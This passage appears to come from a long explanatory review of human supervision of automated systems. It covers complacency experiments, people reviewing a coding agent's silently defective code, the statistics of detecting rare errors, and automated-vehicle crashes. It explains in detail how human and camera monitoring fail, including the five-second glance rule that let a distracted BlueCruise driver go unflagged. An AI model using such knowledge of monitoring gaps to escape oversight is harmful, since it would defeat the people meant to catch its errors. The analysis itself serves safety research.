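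Because participants had to click on a reading to see it, the researchers could tell what each person had checked. Seven of the 18 had not opened all the readings they needed. Failing to check is the most obvious way to make a commission error, and people seem to skip checks partly because of the effort involved. Over the period when the aid was right, participants completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complicated ones. Those whose aid carried out the whole repair were especially likely to skip the extra actions needed to tell two similar faults apart.

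The other 11 had opened every reading they needed and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. They may have noticed the contradiction and decided to believe the aid, or looked at the numbers without taking them in. Their timing suggested the second explanation. They spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas participants who caught the error spent longer than usual, presumably because the readings didn't fit the diagnosis.

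*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, first reported the results of the experiment with 88 students. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Of the 11 participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not checked everything. Another 4 had opened all the readings but could not correctly recall what they showed. Only one remembered the contrary evidence, and he could not clearly explain why he had ignored it.

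This fits the attention model well, though the numbers are very small. Memory could also be partly responsible. Three of the four participants who misremembered the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much lower. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they may have seen the low number and later remembered the one that fitted their decision. However, only 4 of the 77 participants who rejected the diagnosis had similar gaps in their memory.

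The people who opened everything are the most troubling cases for a clinic. If the physicist opens the tab with the scan date and approves plan 2,001 anyway, the computer will log a complete review. A manager who uses such logs to measure the quality of supervision will count her as careful.

### Is complacency a useful concept?

Some researchers think psychologists have been too quick to call people complacent. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove that someone monitored badly. A supervisor with several instruments has to look away from one to read another, so even someone who checks each at the ideal rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, researchers must work out how often an ideal supervisor would check and then show that the real one checks less often. Merritt and colleagues also call it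 somewhat circular to infer complacency only from the error it is supposed to explain.

Seldom checking a system that rarely fails can be rational. Suppose that one output in 1,000 is wrong, that each undetected error does harm equivalent to losing 100 hours of work, and that a check always finds any error. Each check then saves an average of six minutes, so a five-minute check is worth doing but a ten-minute check is not. If only one output in 10,000 is wrong, the average saving is 36 seconds, and even a one-minute check takes more time than it saves.

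Supervisors, however, rarely know the error rate. The physicist has seen 2,000 correct plans, but if errors occur at random, a system that gets one plan in 670 wrong has about a 5% chance of producing 2,000 correct plans in a row. Preventing an error that injures someone may also be worth far more than 100 hours of work. Moray and Inagaki are right that judging complacency requires a standard, but in high-harm work a supervisor's good experience with a system is not enough to set that standard.

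Manzey and colleagues accepted the criticism and built such a standard into AutoCAMS. They worked out which readings each diagnosis required and measured how many of those readings the participants opened. By this standard, most participants were not very complacent. In the experiment with 56 students, those with an aid opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, and that share did not fall over time. They cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which the researchers consider a sensible way to save effort. But the standard measures only what people look at, so the 11 participants who opened everything and still accepted the wrong answer would get a perfect score.

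Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more radical objection in 2004, arguing that complacency is an everyday label that only appears to explain anything. If a pilot misses a failure, an investigator can call the pilot complacent and cite the missed failure as evidence, so no observation could prove the investigator wrong. They also complained that such terms replace one vague label with another. The definition in the US aviation incident database, which Gawron quotes, does this by describing complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance.

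Blaming a crash on complacency can hide what a designer needs to change. An Air Inter flight crashed near Strasbourg on 20 January 1992, and Gawron cites an article that uses it as an example of pilots who relied too much on automation. Gouraud and colleagues give a more specific explanation. The crew had selected the wrong units for the descent, so the aircraft came down much more steeply than they intended. The units appeared on the selection button but not on the display, which is a fault a designer can correct.

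Statistics based on incident reports have a similar problem. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis that found a probable failure of vigilance in 77% of the incidents that involved suspected over-reliance on automation. The analysts inferred both the over-reliance and the failure of vigilance from accounts of the incidents, so the figure cannot show that one caused the other.

Defenders of the concept reply that researchers can measure complacency before anything goes wrong, by recording where people look or which readings they open, and then make predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, if complacency is a matter of divided attention, it should largely disappear when people have only one task, as it did in the 1993 study. This reply works well for laboratory research, but Dekker and Hollnagel's objection remains strong for accident reports, because investigators often have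 no record of how much the person checked on the days when nothing happened.

### Supervising AI agents

Most of these experiments used simple automated aids that predated modern AI. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied similar behaviour with a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software by itself. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users, several of whom described such behaviour. One checked an AI system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube videos while the agent worked.

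In the main experiment, 36 people each supervised the agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and triggered a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, so it passed the checks even though it was wrong. The instructions said that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

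Participants corrected only 28 of the 71 silent defects with available results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required checks, but often the extra work could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how many cases reached each stage of this kind of check.

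| Stage of the check | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| The participant did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| The participant tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The test produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected the other two defects without a targeted test. In five cases, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it, similar to the AutoCAMS participants who looked at readings without taking them in. Participants missed many more defects at an earlier stage, because their checks were too general or tested for the wrong problem. AutoCAMS participants had learned which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis, but the programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong.

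An obvious failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They corrected 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when they had completed a task with correct code in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, because the second figure comes from six people. It also differs from the result in AutoCAMS, where people kept checking carefully for two hours after a single early failure.

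The study shows that people can supervise an AI agent actively and confidently and still miss most of its hidden errors. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, so the study does not show that rare failures made people complacent. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, so they may check more carefully at work.

Some of the misses probably reflect a lack of skill. Beginners in the programming language corrected 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. No group wrote the code without the agent, so we don't know how many of the same mistakes the participants would have made themselves. AutoCAMS provides much stronger evidence that the machine's answer caused the error, because the group without an aid showed that trained people could find the fault.

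## How much does a supervisor add when errors are rare?

A supervisor can be useful while missing most of a system's errors, and can do more harm than good even if they catch most of them. Simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be the system's error rate, so p = 0.01 means one output in 100 is wrong. Let d be the detection rate, the share of those errors that the supervisor catches and corrects. The share of all outputs that stay wrong after review is then p(1 − d).

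### Fewer errors, and fewer to catch

Suppose the first version of the radiotherapy software gets one plan in 100 wrong, and the physicist catches 80% of the errors. Among 1,000 plans, 10 are wrong, she catches 8, and 2 reach patients. A better version gets only one plan in 1,000 wrong. Because errors are now rare, her detection rate falls to 30%. On average, 1,000 plans now contain one error, and 0.7 errors reach patients.

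Patients are safer, since uncaught errors have fallen by about two-thirds. But the physicist now prevents only 0.3 errors per 1,000 plans, down from 8. At five minutes a plan, she used to catch one error for every 10 hours of reviewing, and now catches one for every 278 hours. If the clinic stopped reviewing plans, one error per 1,000 plans would go uncaught with the new version, half as many as with the old version and her review.

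More accurate software does not always make patients safer. If the physicist had caught 95% of the old version's errors, only 0.5 per 1,000 would have reached patients. With the new version and a detection rate of 30%, 0.7 per 1,000 would reach them, so patients would be worse off even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes.

The total number of missed errors can also fall while the most harmful ones increase. Suppose that one of the old version's ten errors per 1,000 plans would injure a patient, while the other nine only waste machine time, and that the engineers fix those nine. When the physicist caught 80% of errors of every kind, 0.2 dangerous plans per 1,000 got past her. Now that she catches only 30%, 0.7 do. She misses two-thirds fewer errors in total, but injuries have more than tripled. This could easily happen, because engineers usually find frequent faults before rare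 ones, regardless of how much harm they do.

Errors may also come in clusters. An average of one in 1,000 could mean that a faulty update spoils 20 plans in a week after 19,980 correct ones. If the physicist has an independent 30% chance of catching each error, she has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one, and the clinic can then recheck the rest. But she will miss all 20 if they share a flaw that her screen does not show.

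*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes cascades, in which an AI agent's errors multiply within a single task because one mistake influences several later steps. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's.

### The cost of false overrides

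The calculation so far leaves out false overrides. Let f be the share of the system's correct outputs that the supervisor overrides. Supervision then removes errors from a share p·d of all outputs and adds errors to a share (1 − p)·f. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the supervisor helps only if p·d is greater than (1 − p)·f.

With the old software, the physicist could spoil up to 8 in every 1,000 correct plans before she did more harm than good. With the new version, the limit is 0.0003 divided by 0.999, or about 3 in 10,000. Few people are that accurate even at easy tasks. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures of ordinary objects. When tools were rare, participants reported a tool in about 6 of every 10,000 pictures that had none, which is twice the physicist's limit.

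However, a false alarm doesn't have to lead to a false override. If the physicist queries a sound plan and a colleague confirms it, the patient still gets the right treatment after a short delay. A clinic can keep f low by letting one person stop a plan but requiring two people to change it.

An uncaught error and a false override seldom do equal harm. If the first does harm M and the second does harm F, the supervisor helps when p·d·M is greater than (1 − p)·f·F. Suppose a wrong plan from the software does 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary change to a correct one. The highest f at which the physicist still helps then rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. If she wrongly changes 1% of correct plans, then over 1,000 plans she prevents 30 units of harm and causes 10, where one unit is the harm from one unnecessary change. The clinic must weigh the net benefit of 20 units against the cost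 of her time.

Unnecessary interventions are more dangerous in driving. Someone who grabs the wheel from a car that was steering correctly can cause a crash as bad as the one they were trying to prevent. M and F are then about equal, so the strict limit applies again.

### How little a clean record proves

The physicist cannot do this calculation because she does not know the error rate, p, and can infer little about it from a run of correct plans. If errors occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that chance is about 37%.

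Even this assumes that she recognises every error. If she catches only 30% of them, she notices an error in 0.03% of plans, so the chance that she notices none in 2,000 plans is about 55%. She could have noticed none because the software is good or because she missed the errors, and she can't tell which unless someone traces later injuries back to the plans. With the old software, her chance of noticing no error in 1,000 plans was only about 1 in 3,000, so she would soon have learned that it made mistakes.

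### Signal detection theory

In practice, d and f, which we have treated separately so far, rise and fall together because both depend on how much evidence the supervisor wants before intervening. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off. Engineers developed it for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists later applied it to human judgement.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with a simplified example about glaucoma, an eye disease associated with high pressure in the eye. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units, and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. Between 10 and 40, a doctor cannot be sure, and has to choose a threshold above which to diagnose the disease. A lower threshold finds more disease but also gives more healthy people a false alarm. In the paper's breast cancer example,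 a lower threshold could raise the share of cancers found from 80% to 95%, and the share of healthy women with a false alarm from 20% to 50%.

The theory separates two aspects of performance, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two kinds of case apart, and it improves with better evidence or more skill. The criterion is the threshold the person applies to that evidence, and a supervisor can change it without getting any better at telling the cases apart.

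The best threshold follows from the costs above. Let x be the evidence in a particular case, such as how odd a plan looks. Intervening is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected harm it causes:

p × P(x | error) × M > (1 − p) × P(x | correct) × F

Here P(x | error) is the probability of seeing that evidence when the output is wrong, and P(x | correct) is the probability of seeing it when the output is right. Rearranging gives the threshold:

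P(x | error) / P(x | correct) > [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the evidence is among wrong outputs than among correct ones. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* gives an equivalent rule for rewards. The best threshold is where the curves for the two categories cross, after scaling each curve by how common its category is and by the reward for a correct answer.

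Suppose missing an error is as bad as overriding a correct output. If half of all outputs are wrong, a supervisor should intervene when an output has an oddity that is more common in wrong outputs than in correct ones. If one output in 1,000 is wrong, the oddity has to be more than 999 times as common in wrong outputs. A rational supervisor would therefore approve a plan with an oddity 500 times as common in wrong plans as in correct ones, because the plan would still probably be correct. If a missed error is 100 times as bad as a false override, the threshold at that error rate drops from 999 to about 10.

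The table shows the effect on a supervisor whose sensitivity never changes. The numbers come from a model in which the evidence follows two bell curves, one for wrong outputs and one for correct ones, with averages two standard deviations apart.

| Error rate | Harm of a missed error compared with a false override | Likelihood ratio needed | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
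| 1 in 2 | Equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | Equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 999 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times as great | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |

Even an ideal supervisor catches a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a low detection rate doesn't prove carelessness. A supervisor with a high detection rate can still cause more harm than she prevents. Suppose the physicist got used to a practice set in which half of the plans were wrong, then applied the same threshold at work, where one in 1,000 is wrong. She would catch 84% of the errors but also override 16% of the correct plans. Even if missing an error were 100 times as harmful as overriding a correct plan, she would cause nearly twice as much harm as she prevented.

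Accuracy is also a misleading measure here. A supervisor who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time if one output in 1,000 is wrong. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, simulated a task in which false alarms were penalized much more heavily than misses. The most accurate threshold was right in 84% of cases and earned 7.1 points, while the highest-scoring threshold was right in 82% and earned 7.5. Lynn and Barrett also point out that people choose a poor threshold if they misjudge the penalties or how common the targets are. A supervisor who has gone a long time without seeing an error can easily misjudge how common errors are.

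### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested how the rarity of a target affects people searching for it in images. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Each picture stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered, unlike the brief signals in the older vigilance experiments.

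*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that false alarms fell as misses rose, as signal detection theory predicts if people raise their threshold. People also gave up searching sooner. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* compares this to looking for lions in a local park, where nobody would search for long or shout at the first glimpse of brown fur. It also describes an experiment in which volunteers missed about 20% of the guns and knives in luggage when half of the bags contained one, and about 40% when one in 50 did.

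Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the tool just after they had pressed the key for "no tool". Twenty people each searched 1,400 pictures for tools, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the pictures had one, and half of the people could correct their previous answer. People who could not correct answers missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as tools became rarer, compared with 4%, 10% and 10% for those who could. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the effect came from hasty key presses. They doubted that the effect explained the misses of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and cited a 2003 study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

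Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but the radiologists read so many other scans that only about 1% of all their cases did. They missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one session and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

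This is strong evidence that the effect goes beyond hasty key presses, though rarity was not the only difference between the two conditions. The six radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, and only one person had read each added case in the clinic. The result is also compatible with the 2003 study, which used a measure that combines performance across all thresholds and so stays the same if radiologists only become more reluctant to report a cancer. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses when targets were rare, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

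*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of these experiments, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by an average of 1.80 standard deviations, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Supervisors seldom get such quick feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. The cause is also disputed, as *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to drifting attention.

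Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues reviewed used targets that appeared in 2% to 5% of images, far more often than one in 1,000. The best evidence on rarer targets comes from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of searches in a luggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of searches but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The 30% detection rate assumed for the physicist is therefore plausible, although players had little at stake and were looking for many things at once.

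Adding supervisors can lead to more missed errors if they decide by majority vote. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. A majority vote is worse than a single person's judgement whenever each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If three physicists each catch 30% of errors independently, a majority of them catches only 22%. If any one of them can stop a plan, they catch 66%, but they raise nearly three times as many false alarms as one physicist would.

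### Rare errors with AI assistance

AI can change how rare targets are among the cases a person sees. In "learning to defer", a system decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three such methods on chest X-rays, using training images of which about 3% showed a collapsed lung. When the methods passed on about a tenth of all cases, these included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. Collapsed lungs were about four to five times as common among the cases passed on as among all cases.

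People should miss targets less often when targets are more common, but an unexpected mix of cases can cause other errors. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies that an AI system had passed on. When most of the pictures were of one type, participants became less accurate on that type, whichever it was. This differs from the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss the rare type. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt their answers after giving the same one many times. That explanation came from exploratory analyses, and a study of galaxy pictures is weak evidence about how people make decisions about patients.

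Tests with radiologists usually include far more AI errors than occur in practice, because otherwise each reader would need to see thousands of cases. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study with 60 mammograms, in which the AI missed a cancer in 14 and raised a false alarm in another 14. Where the AI missed a cancer, radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 32% higher without its help than with it. Because the AI was wrong in nearly half of the cases, the results are weak evidence of how many errors radiologists would catch if it were wrong once in 1,000 cases.

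AI can also reduce false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case from the same study in which 6 of 10 readers marked a harmless area when working alone, but only 2 did with the AI. A clinic that measured only missed cancers would overlook this benefit.

Reducing misses without adding false alarms is difficult. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and this also increased false alarms. Showing the computer's advice later may offer a better trade-off. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers if they searched each mammogram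 before seeing the areas the computer marked. False alarms did not increase, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from people being more willing to report a cancer.

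## How well do people supervise automated vehicles?

People supervise automated vehicles in three roles. The driver of a partly automated car watches the road while the car steers. A test driver is an employee who does much the same in a prototype that engineers expect to make mistakes. A remote worker sits in an office and helps driverless cars that get stuck. Drivers may have only a second or two to prevent a crash. Remote workers usually have longer, because a car that needs help can slow down or stop, but they see the road only through the car's sensors.

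The engineering body SAE International ranks automated driving from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver does everything else, including noticing when the automation fails. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel.

### Drivers who see the danger and still crash

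Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, put 106 people on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation that still needed supervision. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front suddenly changed lanes, revealing an object (a stationary car or a garbage bag) in the car's path. The researchers tried explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders to keep watching. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers still crashed while looking at the object.

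These drivers had seen the car drive itself safely for half an hour and apparently expected it to handle the object too. Victor and colleagues conclude that an engaged driver has to understand that action is needed, and that watching the road with both hands on the wheel does not guarantee this understanding. The drivers failed in a similar way to the AutoCAMS participants who opened every reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

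The rate on real roads could be quite different. With 76 drivers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19% to 39%. People may also feel safer on a test track than on a motorway, and some may have judged that a garbage bag was not worth swerving for. But the experiment shows that a driver can pass every outward test of attention and still not intervene.

Drivers also react later when the car does the steering. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared the two in a simulator. In three events where a hazard developed, drivers using hands-off automation made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. When they drove manually, most responded proactively.

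Takeovers go better when drivers can anticipate the failure. DeGuzman (2019) taught 16 people to recognise situations in which the automation would fail, and compared their responses to these failures with their responses to failures that gave no warning, such as a mechanical fault. Before the predictable failures, drivers changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took control sooner. The study was small, and it does not show how drivers respond to failures they haven't been taught to expect.

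Many drivers intervene early in everyday use. For *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of Full Self-Driving. They described switching the system off when they expected it to fail, when it steered erratically and when it was about to run a red light. Of those interviewed, 91% were men, and most were recruited through online forums for enthusiasts, so they may know more about the system's weaknesses than most owners. They also could not report failures they had not noticed.

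Attention seems to get worse with experience. Nordhoff cites a study in which Level 2 drivers spent more time on other tasks the longer they had used the system, by both objective measurements and their own reports. The same drivers said they trusted the system more and focused more on the road. Nordhoff also reviews research that found Autopilot users sleeping at the wheel or tricking the steering sensor into registering their hands. A half-hour experiment therefore probably underestimates how inattentive some owners become.

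### What a driver-monitoring camera can miss

Carmakers try to keep Level 2 drivers attentive with cameras that track where they look. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed how such a camera can fail. Each involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise in its hands-free mode. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes. It comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not impose them.

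In San Antonio, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 mph, and neither its driver nor the car itself braked. In the last five seconds, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He glanced at the road three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring software classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

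The software worked as Ford had designed it. It treated drivers as distracted only after they had looked away from the road for more than five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance back restarted the count. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 would spend 96% of the time looking away without triggering an alert.

The second crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m., when a Ford travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. NTSB attributed the crash to the Ford driver's alcohol impairment, distraction (probably by a phone), over-reliance on the automation and speeding. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it, so the Ford driver could have used a phone without getting an alert.

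Both crashes resembled the experiment by Victor and colleagues, because a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. The Ford was also unlikely to respond by itself, because above 65 mph its cruise control was designed to ignore any vehicle that its sensors had never registered as moving. Engineers feared that it would otherwise brake for signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this limitation. A driver who had often seen the car slow down for traffic had little reason to expect that it would drive into a parked vehicle.

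The NTSB recommended that Ford make the camera add up short distractions over time and distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it. It also asked the regulator to require effective driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. European and insurance-industry test programmes already apply stricter standards than US law. These changes would have helped in San Antonio, where the driver was not watching the road, but they would do less for people like the 21 in the test-track study, who were already looking at the object.

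A Ford spokesperson told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which was about the design. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported in March 2026 that the case had no trial date.

### Investigations of Tesla

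The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates US vehicle safety and can order recalls, opened an investigation in October 2025 into 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving. The news agency Xinhua reported that NHTSA was reviewing 58 reports of cars that broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

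The driver of a Level 2 car is supposed to brake when it runs a red light, so these crashes suggest failures of supervision as well as of software. They do not show how often supervision fails, because there is usually no crash to report when a driver stops the car in time, and the regulator does not know how often drivers do so.

Fatal crashes are also hard to interpret. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal records that list one of Tesla's systems as switched on, but redactions limit what the public can learn about them. Sometimes the driver's own action matters more, as in the crash described in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026). A count of crashes with the system "engaged" can therefore include both drivers who failed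 to act and drivers who acted wrongly.

Manufacturers do not learn about every crash. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when an employee saw the driver's post on an online forum. The NTSB concluded that the federal data on Level 2 crashes are probably incomplete, and that companies differ in how they find crashes and how many they report. A comparison between Tesla and Ford based on these reports would partly reflect how well each company tracks its cars.

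### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's prototype self-driving cars struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver was alone in the car and responsible for taking over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the driver.

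| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down at the bottom of the centre console, where she has put her phone. |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead. |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her. |
| About 2 | The last chance to stop the car in time with full braking passes. |
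| 1.2 | The software registers an imminent collision and holds back from braking for one second. |
| 1 | The operator looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software starts a plan to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left. |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Its software had classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each change of category erased her earlier positions, so the software could not predict her path. It also did not account for people who cross a road away from a crossing, although operators often met them and trained for them.

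The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed she had not. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond.

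The operator was experienced and well trained by the standards of the job. She had completed a three-week course, had driven this route 73 times with the software in control, and had earned a reward for her performance in late 2017. Uber's cars had covered the route about 50,000 times. A long run of uneventful trips tends to breed complacency, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of it. That explanation may be too general, because she had started a television show before the drive, in breach of a clear rule. But complacency may help explain why she thought this was safe.

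Uber had made the job harder about five months before the crash. Until then, two people had ridden in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet made recording easier, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it, and no colleague was there to notice if she stopped watching.

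The company also had the means to catch her earlier. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule through these checks. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Managers therefore knew that some operators used their phones, but not how many.

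Automatic braking could have made up for some of this. The car, a Volvo, had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but independent tests on a closed course also found that the system could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

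The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's braking system on and limited the speed to 25 mph.

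Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. In July 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone describes this kind of outcome, although the operator had more power to prevent the harm than the people in Elish's typical cases, since she could have put the phone away.

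### Remote workers and the vehicles they help

Brown (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Is Non-Negotiable*, describes how Waymo's driverless cars can contact a remote worker when they meet something ambiguous, such as roadworks with unclear signs. The worker looks at live sensor data and gives general guidance, such as driving slowly through the roadworks in the right-hand lane, but the car does the steering and braking itself. Brown credits this arrangement for Waymo's good safety record, but the record does not show how much of the benefit comes from the remote staff and how much from the software.

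It is safer for a remote worker to advise a car than to drive it, partly because of delay. Video takes time to reach the worker, the worker takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second, so a worker steering it directly would be reacting to where it had been. If the worker only gives advice, the car can keep avoiding obstacles in the meantime, so the delay matters much less unless the car has stopped somewhere dangerous.

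Remote workers also lack context. They have not seen the last few miles of the journey, cannot feel the car brake, and may not hear what a police officer is shouting. They join in the middle of a problem with no time to get a feel for it, unlike Bainbridge's operators, who had that time before a shift. A worker who misreads the scene can respond wrongly to a car that has stopped as a precaution, for example by approving a closed route.

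A simple formula gives the largest number of vehicles that one person could attend:

Number of vehicles = (time a vehicle runs alone + time per call) / time per call

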